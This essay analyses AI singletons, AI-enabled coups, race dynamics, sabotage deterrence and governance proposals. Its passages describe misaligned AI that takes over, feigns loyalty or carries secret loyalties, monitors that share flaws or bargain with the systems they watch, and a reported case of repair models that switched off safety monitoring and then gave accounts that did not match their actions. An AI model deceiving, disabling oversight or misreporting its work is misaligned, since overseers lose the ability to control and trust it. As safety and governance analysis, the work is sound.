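Concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power would cause harm and why nothing would correct it. That explanation depends on who or what controls the dominant system.

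| Who controls the singleton | Old danger in another form | New danger |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with goals its makers did not intend | People lose control, as they could to several misaligned AIs | No other AI can bargain on people's behalf |
| A few people, through an AI that obeys them | Dictatorship | The rulers need no human supporters and may never lose power |
| An institution that answers to humanity broadly | Insiders capture it, majorities oppress minorities, or officials leave everything to AI | Nobody can flee abroad or learn from another country |

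### A misaligned AI without rivals

If a single misaligned AI dominated, people would have no aligned AI to bargain for them. In the AI Futures Project's story about rival AIs, humanity kept Earth and a quarter of space because the aligned AI Elara-3 was strong enough to negotiate for that share. A misaligned AI that had already defeated all opposition would have no reason to offer such a deal. Even if it were otherwise indifferent to people, it would have a reason to take away their chips and laboratories, because they might build another AI. If every AI is misaligned, however, people may fare no better with several than with one, as MIRI's researchers argue.

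In one respect, a single misaligned AI could be less dangerous than several. It would have no equal to fight, so people would not be caught in a war between AIs. It would also have no reason to threaten people to blackmail another AI that cared about them. But people would still be in danger if it wanted the land and energy they need to live.

The AI's goals could also be only slightly wrong. Suppose it aims to make people happy but measures happiness by brain activity, and so keeps everyone sedated. If other AIs governed other countries, people there could see this and object, but under a single dominant AI they would be sedated too.

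### How power could become permanent

Human rulers have always been replaceable, if only because they die. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe five ways AI could change this. A ruler might no longer need the generals and officials who can stage a coup. Ordinary people might lose the influence that their work and military service give them. A growing lead in AI could leave foreign rivals unable to challenge the ruler. AI systems could keep enforcing the ruler's values after the ruler's death. Society might also depend on these systems too heavily to switch them off.

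A singleton has no foreign rivals by definition, but the other four conditions take time or deliberate effort to achieve. A newly formed singleton might still rely on human engineers and soldiers, who could overthrow it. This early period would probably be people's best chance to correct a mistake, if they recognised it.

People living under a singleton might not recognise the danger. Cotra suggests that if AI could write propaganda able to persuade people of virtually anything, people might need another AI to filter what reaches them. Under a singleton, the ruler's own AI could end up doing the filtering. A singleton's censor would not have to contend with the foreign broadcasters and smuggled books that censors face today.

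### Coups with AI instead of soldiers

A few people could also gain sole control by seizing a government that already has powerful AI. Coups have been rare in stable democracies, partly because plotters need many others to go along with them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking could remove that need. They identify three risk factors.

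One danger is "singular loyalty", where AI systems openly obey a single leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the head of state and the law, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

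AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until the army bought a compromised system. Because many AI workers can be copies of a few models, a plotter would not have to recruit them one by one. But auditors with good enough AI of their own might detect the loyalty.

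The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company could have about 10^23 operations per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as an American worker, so together they could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people. The range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even the low end would give one chief executive the equivalent of a quarter of the world's roughly 20 million full-time research workers.

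These risks reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties from everyone else's AI. They might not need to control a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when they could keep other forces from intervening.

A coup in one country does not create a singleton, and outsiders could still help to remove the new ruler. But if the country led the world in AI, its ruler might come to dominate other countries too. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leading country could stop others from developing powerful AI, invent weapons that upset the balance of power as much as nuclear weapons did, or outgrow them.

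A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover if the plotters are wrong about whom their AI obeys. An AI that was only pretending to be loyal could help them seize power and then take that power from them. By then, they would have given the AI weapons and pushed aside the officials who might have stopped it.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the paper, described a slower way for a few people to gain power. In her scenario, elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from big technology companies. Voters have no jobs, so they back whoever offers the largest state payments. A handful of people decide foreign policy and where to invest. Most of this matches gradual disempowerment, and an ordinary voter might not be able to tell the difference. But a few humans are still in control at the end,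 and removing them would do more good than realigning their AI.

### How likely is rule by a few?

*AI-Enabled Coups* gives no overall probability and makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay from Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

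More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two most likely are that an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. That figure is lower mainly because the company's own government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

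The 23% is a considered guess. nonplus says the ranges around it are wide and that it mixes gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model can make the guesses consistent but not better informed. A sceptic could point out that the world is far from this outcome today. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

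The 23% figure depends on both assumptions, so someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of success if it does, should put this kind of outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%. Coups that rely on misaligned AI would add to that, though the people behind them might not stay in control for long. The other 77% includes rule by 30 people or by 3,000, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of democracy.

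### A singleton that answers to everyone

A world republic or an AI that served all of humanity would avoid the worst of these dangers, at least at first. People could still gradually lose influence over it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a world government whose AIs did all the work would need its citizens no more than a national government in the same position would. Without rivals, it could keep people in charge and not fall behind, but it would also face no outside pressure to treat them well.

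A system that faithfully represented people could also lock in their mistakes. If the world had united in 1750 under a government that reflected the views of its most influential citizens, that government would probably have permitted slavery. In reality, campaigners persuaded the British Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807, and Britain then used its navy against other countries' slave ships. Under a world government, the campaigners would have had to win everywhere at once instead of starting with one country, although a victory would also have freed people worldwide.

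Today's moral views may include serious mistakes, and nobody knows which views are wrong. A broadly accountable singleton would therefore have to let people experiment with different ways of living and change its own rules in response to what they learned. Local self-government could help, but a region would have limited room to experiment if the centre could overrule it and nobody outside could defend it.

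### One controller or many

The number of controllers affects the spread of outcomes, as an example with illustrative figures shows. Suppose whoever controls a share of the world's resources has a 60% chance of using it well and otherwise wastes all of it. One controller might have everything, or ten might each have a tenth and succeed or fail independently.

| | Average share used well | Chance that everything goes well | Chance of losing everything |
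|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Ten controllers | 60% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Ten, with a 20% risk of a war that destroys everything | 48% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Ten, with the same risk of war, where half of those that fail later reform | 64% | 9% | 20% |

In the top two rows, dividing power doesn't change the average, but it makes both total success and total failure very unlikely. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing everything should therefore much prefer ten controllers, though the choice shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the average.

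The risk of war makes ten controllers worse on average than one. But if the controllers that fail can see others succeeding, and half of them reform, the average rises above 60% again. A defender of a singleton therefore has to show either that war and selection would do more harm than this correction does good, or that a singleton could correct itself.

Like the three developers in the earlier example, the ten controllers might not fail independently. If a shared flaw made them fail together, the chance of losing everything would rise towards 40% even without a war.

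Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among those who shape the future, which has both costs and benefits. One cost is losing opportunities for moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care less about. Suppose one controller mostly wants to preserve Earth's wilderness and another mostly wants to settle space, and each values its favourite at 90 points and the other at 10. Splitting both equally gives each controller 50 points, but if the first takes Earth and the second takes space, each gets 90. A single controller might never consider what the other would have wanted.

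### Competition inside a singleton

A singleton is one power from the outside, but it could contain billions of AI systems with different jobs. 80,000 Hours' interview with Hadshar touches on struggles between factions inside AI-powered organisations. A singleton could have such struggles too, even if all its AIs began as copies of one model.

The singleton's copies would diverge as they learned. An AI that has run factories for ten years might come to value output for its own sake, while one that has run courts might not. Departments would also compete for chips and electricity, and the singleton could end up selecting for those that exaggerate their results. Suppose two departments start out equal, and the centre allocates chips each year according to the growth each reports. If both actually grow at the same rate but one inflates its results by 5% a year, the one that exaggerates will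 have 73% of the chips after twenty years.

A ruling AI might also fail to pass its goals on to its successors. The system it uses to design the next generation could betray it, as Agent-4 betrays OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. Even an honest designer could make mistakes. If each generation has a 99% chance of preserving the original goals, the chance that they survive 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the goals to have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, the failure rate per generation would have to be about one in 10,000.

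A singleton could stay unified by controlling all the chips and power stations centrally, having monitors compare each AI with a stored original, and requiring several departments to approve any new model. Software is easier to preserve than a human tradition, because a computer can copy it exactly and check the copy for errors. To support the possibility of permanent rule, Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that advanced AI could preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely.

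All of these methods could fail. The monitors might share the flaws of the systems they monitor, or bargain with them. Departments that approve each other's models could trade favours. Distance would also make supervision harder, since a signal takes over four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun. A colony there could build its strength for more than eight years before an answer to its first suspicious message arrived.

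Checking every AI against an original also preserves the original's flaws. Letting the systems revise their goals would allow the singleton to correct mistakes, but would also make it easier for a faction to change those goals for its own benefit. This problem is worst for an institution that answers to humanity, because a tyrant can avoid it by keeping the goals fixed and leaving mistakes uncorrected.

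If a few people rule through a single AI, they may turn on one another, because someone has to decide what the AI does when they disagree. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a coup leader could eventually replace even close allies with AI. Allies who know this have a reason to strike first, so a ruling group of 24 might soon shrink.

If the dominant system split into factions, the dangers of a multipolar world would return, possibly in a worse form. Each faction might control part of the same military system and know its weak points. Ordinary people might by then have no army or AI of their own to protect them.

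### The race to be first

Some of the dangers arise before any one system dominates. If the winner gets everything, each competitor has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or to rush. A careful winner has a 10% chance of ending up with a misaligned AI, and a winner that rushed has a 30% chance. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time; otherwise each wins half the time. The table shows the chance that the first developer wins with an aligned AI.

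| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 45% | 18% |
| First developer rushes | 56% | 35% |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush, and each has a 35% chance of winning with an aligned system, though each would have had a 45% chance if both had been careful. The chance of a misaligned winner rises from 10% to 30%.

The incentive to rush weakens if coming second isn't a disaster. Suppose second place is worth half as much as first, as long as the winner's AI is aligned. Against a careful rival, being careful is then worth 67.5% of the prize on average, and rushing 65%. A developer that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. But a government may think a foreign dictatorship's victory would be as bad as extinction, in which case second place is worth nothing to it.

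MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries or companies competing over AI might buy up rare minerals, chipmaking materials and sites for power stations before others recognise their importance. This could give the buyer a decisive advantage even if its technological lead is small.

A country that expects to lose the race might attack first, for the same reason that A attacks B in the earlier bargaining example. The prospect of a singleton makes this reason unusually strong, because the loser may never have another chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think cyberattacks would be especially tempting, because they could give the attacker control of an AI-run army, while bombs could only destroy its weapons.

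### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a takeover?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes using this temptation as a deterrent, under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. Because each state expects this response, none should make such a bid. The paper argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position, since data centres are easy to damage. It recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear and build large data centres far from cities.

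The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Critics point out, however, that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. At that stage, the evidence may be little more than rumours about a training run. An intelligence explosion that relied on better software might need no new buildings that satellites could photograph, and it could be over in months.

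False alarms could also outnumber real ones if bids for dominance were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a bid happens in 2% of years, and that spies detect 90% of bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Real alarms would then occur in 1.8% of years and false ones in 4.9%, so an alarm would have a 27% chance of being real. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong nearly three times out of four, and its victim might have nuclear weapons. A government that waited for better evidence could be too late to stop a real bid.

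States could also weaken the threat by hiding or burying data centres, or by keeping copies of their models in many places. Sabotage might then delay a project by only a few months. Supporters can reply that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke it. That is a good argument for hotlines and agreed limits, but the threat might still fail to keep the peace, particularly if a leader thought that one fast, secret push could end the need for deterrence.

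*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues) proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of a broader plan for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, all AI research also becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Publishing the research would shrink the advantage a state could gain in secret, so other states would have less reason to fear sudden defeat and less reason to attack. But countries would still need a way to find hidden data centres, because whoever ran one could use everyone's published research while keeping their own discoveries secret.

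## Do safeguards against one scenario make the other more likely?

Publishing all AI research, as *AI 2040* proposes, would make it harder for one country to pull ahead in secret, but it would also give every company in the world better tools for replacing its staff. Many safeguards have mixed effects like this, because a takeover by one AI requires a large lead, while gradual disempowerment requires competition.

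Some of the apparent harm is only arithmetic. A safeguard that makes takeover less likely also makes gradual disempowerment more likely, even if the hazard of disempowerment hasn't changed, as in the earlier example of competing risks. The total risk still falls, so this is no reason to reject the safeguard. A safeguard does real damage only if it raises the other scenario's hazard.

The table gives a rough judgement of how six common proposals would affect each hazard. "Disputed" marks entries where there are serious arguments that the proposal would have no effect or the opposite effect.

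| Safeguard | Hazard of sudden takeover by one AI | Hazard of gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the leading projects into one | Lower, because fewer developers cut corners to win (disputed) | Higher, because everyone depends on one supplier with close ties to the state (disputed) |
| Restrict access to strong models | Higher, because outsiders have nothing as good to defend themselves with (disputed) | Lower, because companies can't replace staff with AI they can't buy |
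| Spread access widely | Lower, because more people can defend themselves (disputed) | Higher, because every company can automate and has rivals that do (disputed) |
| Slow development | Lower, because alignment research gets more time (disputed if only some developers slow down) | Lower, because laws and institutions have time to adapt (disputed) |
| Test models from outside | Lower, because testers may catch a misaligned model before it gains power | Little change, because the tests examine models and not who runs the economy |
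| Keep people in economic and political roles | Lower, because an AI finds fewer automated armies and ministries to capture | Lower, because institutions still need people (disputed if rivals automate) |

Whether slowing AI development reduces the risk of gradual disempowerment depends on what people do with the extra time. Companies can keep replacing staff with existing models during a slowdown. The delay lowers the risk if governments use it to find ways to keep citizens influential, but if they hand more decisions to AI instead, it leaves more time for people to gradually lose control.

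Keeping people in their roles looks best in the table. It could also help prevent coups, as *Liberty by Design* suggests, because leaders would still depend on people who could walk out. But human labour would be expensive, and a country that insisted on it might fall behind one that didn't, so this safeguard probably needs an agreement among rival countries.

### One Western project or several?

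The most detailed analysis of a merger is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. One argument for a merger is that it would reduce racing, since a single Western project could spend months on safety tests without a Western competitor overtaking it. Another is that there would be fewer developers, each of which might build a misaligned AI.

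Speeding up the West's AI development now by pooling its chips could lengthen its lead over China. That lead might let the West slow down or pause later, at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and AI far beyond it.

A merger might also improve security. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it really wanted. The companies avoid the measures that might stop it because they would fall behind their competitors. A single project would have less reason to avoid those measures, and it could use the government's best security.

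Forethought thinks all these benefits of merging projects could be smaller than they look. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically impossible to pause when a pause was most needed.

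The security benefit of merging projects depends on how much harder thieves would try. If three projects each have a 10% chance a year of losing their model to thieves, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one project loses its model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A merged project is therefore safer if its chance stays below 27%. But it would be an unusually valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought expects a merger would do more to keep models away from small groups than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

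Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI developers into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No independent developer would be left with the expertise to notice if the project's AI was secretly loyal to someone. The project would have no commercial reason to sell its best AI, so everyone else would be weaker. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

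Good design could reduce these dangers. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. A stricter design would confine the project to the first and most expensive stage of training and ban it from everything else, including lobbying. But while a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, these limits would be a matter of policy, which a project with overwhelming power could ignore.

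This conclusion seems fair, though one reason for it now looks weaker. In 2024, Forethought thought it feasible to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies, but two years later the head of a leading company was still proposing an outline for such a law. A merger would also do little about the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. A freight company with only one AI supplier has as much reason to drop its human managers as one that can choose among five.

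### The case for many AIs

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one. In the Singleton world, safety depends on whether the first people to build the one AI are trustworthy and design it flawlessly. In the Plural world, nearly everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from billions of people who can defend themselves and check each other.

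Naam expects that in a world with many AIs there will be accidents, malicious uses and unintended side effects, as there were after the printing press and the internet. He accepts these because over-concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. He thinks the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so people who want a single AI should have to produce extremely strong evidence.

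His later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), is more practical. He argues that people who run websites and infrastructure need strong AI to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. He also argues that several companies with closed models are much safer than one, and that open-weight models make a monopoly harder still. Naam would also like developers to have their AIs checked by other developers' AIs.

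Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in October 2026 on the Cheeky Pint podcast, in the episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. He would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion (quoted in Parekh, *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, 2026). He argued that society is robust because many people cooperate and keep each other in check. He used to worry that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, and now finds teams of agents that check and compete with each other more promising. But he doesn't think numbers are enough, and said people will eventually need real confidence that the models are aligned and want humans to stay in control.

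Altman wants testing and limits for the most advanced AI models but opposes licences for models a generation or two behind, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with Politico. He accepts that some bad things will happen as a result. He thinks AI can go wrong through loss of control or through too much power gathering in a few hands in the name of safety.

Altman also has a commercial interest, since a world with a trillion AIs would presumably be a good market for a company that sells them. So does his competitor Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for slower progress in September. A general slowdown could protect its lead. None of this shows that either man is insincere, but it is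 a good reason not to let their companies write the rules alone.

### What wide access could make worse

Rod Deyo, a reader, replied to Naam's July essay that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Whether wide access to AI favours defenders probably depends on the kind of attack. On the podcast, Altman discussed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that had gone unnoticed for about 20 years until AI found them. An AI that finds such a flaw can also help fix it, perhaps within hours, but nobody can protect eight billion people that quickly after someone releases a new virus.

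AIs may also be unreliable guards. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. Models helping to repair systems wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring, then gave accounts that didn't match what they had done. OpenAI had not found an explanation. Checks by another company's AI would help only if its models failed in different ways.

Wide access could also intensify the race. Published methods and open models let followers catch up cheaply, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has to move faster. The leader would be less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but each developer would have less time for safety work.

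The argument for plurality is weakest against gradual disempowerment. A world with many AIs could prevent any one of them from taking over and still leave people with nothing to do and no influence. To avoid this, Naam's plural world has to give billions of people lasting power through the AIs they own, which depends on governments protecting people's property after they no longer need people's labour.

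Naam told his interviewer that he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Many people who want tighter control already believe that. So he and they may disagree more about how likely a sudden takeover is than about the value of pluralism.

### Would slower progress help in both cases?

A slowdown might avoid the choice between one project and many, since it could apply to all of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for an American law:

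- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- a way to control the pace of the most advanced development

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the measures to cost it much.

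In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that a runaway process might take six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even these totals probably overstate the delay, because the company's older models can keep doing research during each wait.

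Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, America would resume research if China refused, but only as fast as it had to. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he wants coordination with China alongside limits on chip exports.

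Raschka measured a 93-day American lead over the best Chinese open model, and a 90-day standstill would use up almost all of it. The proposed wait is not a complete standstill, and America's unreleased models may be further ahead. Still, a country acting alone could not repeat such delays for long without losing first place.

The proposal would probably help against a sudden takeover. It slows the feedback loop that could give one AI an overwhelming lead, and evaluators inside the company have a better chance of noticing a misaligned model. But evaluators also need some way to force a response. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank regulators get results because governments can punish banks. Amodei's voluntary measures lack that enforcement power, though a law could provide it.

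The proposal does much less about gradual disempowerment. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only research aimed at improving future models, so the company could still sell the new model on the first day to a bank that wanted to replace its staff. Slower progress would leave more time to change taxes and voting systems, but it would not ensure that anyone made those changes.

Amodei hopes that a responsible company in the lead will push others to act more responsibly, because they compete for the same employees and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in front also speeds up its rivals, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field but says a good example works better from the front. Both effects seem real, and it is hard to tell from Anthropic's record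 which is larger, since nobody knows how fast its rivals would have moved without it.

### When an agreement starts to resemble a singleton

An agreement could slow everyone down for years only if it bound governments as well as companies. At a staff meeting in October, first reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman discussed how AI development might end up under control. In Huxiu's account, the possibilities were a merger of the leading laboratories, a single company powerful enough to stop everyone else, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Altman preferred the agency and rejected the single company, but he also told staff that OpenAI couldn't risk falling behind while it waited for others to agree.

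In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that by the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each further step. An agreement among companies would not be a singleton, since any of them could break it. A treaty that no state could break could be one, because its inspectors would need to know what every large data centre was doing, and its members would need enough power to stop any government that cheated.

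A treaty that covered only AI training runs would not create a singleton as Bostrom defines it, because its members would keep control of their own taxes, armies and laws. But if AI came to determine who wins wars and whose economy grows, whoever set the limits on AI would also control much of the rest.

The danger is greater if the treaty allows one joint project to exceed the limit that binds everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion is large enough. This could be an international project as well as a company, so the international project's members would have to settle who controls it before it succeeded. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft of a treaty for such a project.

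The right to leave is probably the best practical test of whether a treaty creates a singleton. If members can leave with six months' notice, it doesn't, but the race could restart whenever one of them thought it would win. If nobody can ever leave, the race ends, but members lose the easiest way to escape a bad agreement. A treaty could instead expire unless its members renewed it every five years, and use joint teams of inspectors from rival states. This would carry less risk of lock-in than a permanent treaty, but more risk of collapse.

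Verification also works better against sudden takeover than against gradual loss of control. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they can't easily tell whether a minister who signs an AI's recommendation has thought about it. A treaty could require each army to keep a minimum number of human soldiers, but it would be hard to verify that those soldiers could refuse an order and that their refusal would make a difference.

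### How the choice depends on the probabilities

Suppose three forecasters all put the total risk at 40% but divide it differently between the two scenarios. They agree on each policy's effects, which are invented for illustration. A merger would cut the chance of takeover by a third but raise the chance of gradual disempowerment by a fifth. An agreement that only slowed research would cut the chance of takeover by a quarter. A broader agreement that also protected people's economic and political roles would cut both chances by a quarter. Each policy would also add 5 percentage points to the risk that a few people use their new powers to take permanent control.

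| Takeover, gradual disempowerment | No policy | Merger | Slower research only | Broader agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 10% | 40% | 37% | 37.5% | 35% |
| 20%, 20% | 40% | 42% | 40% | 35% |
| 10%, 30% | 40% | 48% | 42.5% | 35% |

The forecaster who mainly fears takeover should prefer a merger to doing nothing, while the other two should oppose it. The forecaster in the middle row should oppose it only because of the 5 points for the danger of rule by a few. Without them, the total risk after a merger would be 37%, so a merger would be worthwhile if good design could remove that danger. The forecaster in the bottom row should oppose even an agreement to slow research, unless it also helps keep people influential.

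The broader agreement is best for all three forecasters if it holds, but it is the hardest to negotiate. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the risk at 40% and rules out a merger. The first forecaster should try for the agreement only if it has more than a 60% chance of success, and otherwise choose the merger. The other two should try even if the chance is small, because they lose nothing by failing. If rivals used the negotiations to catch up or hide data centres, failure would do more harm, and all three would need better odds.
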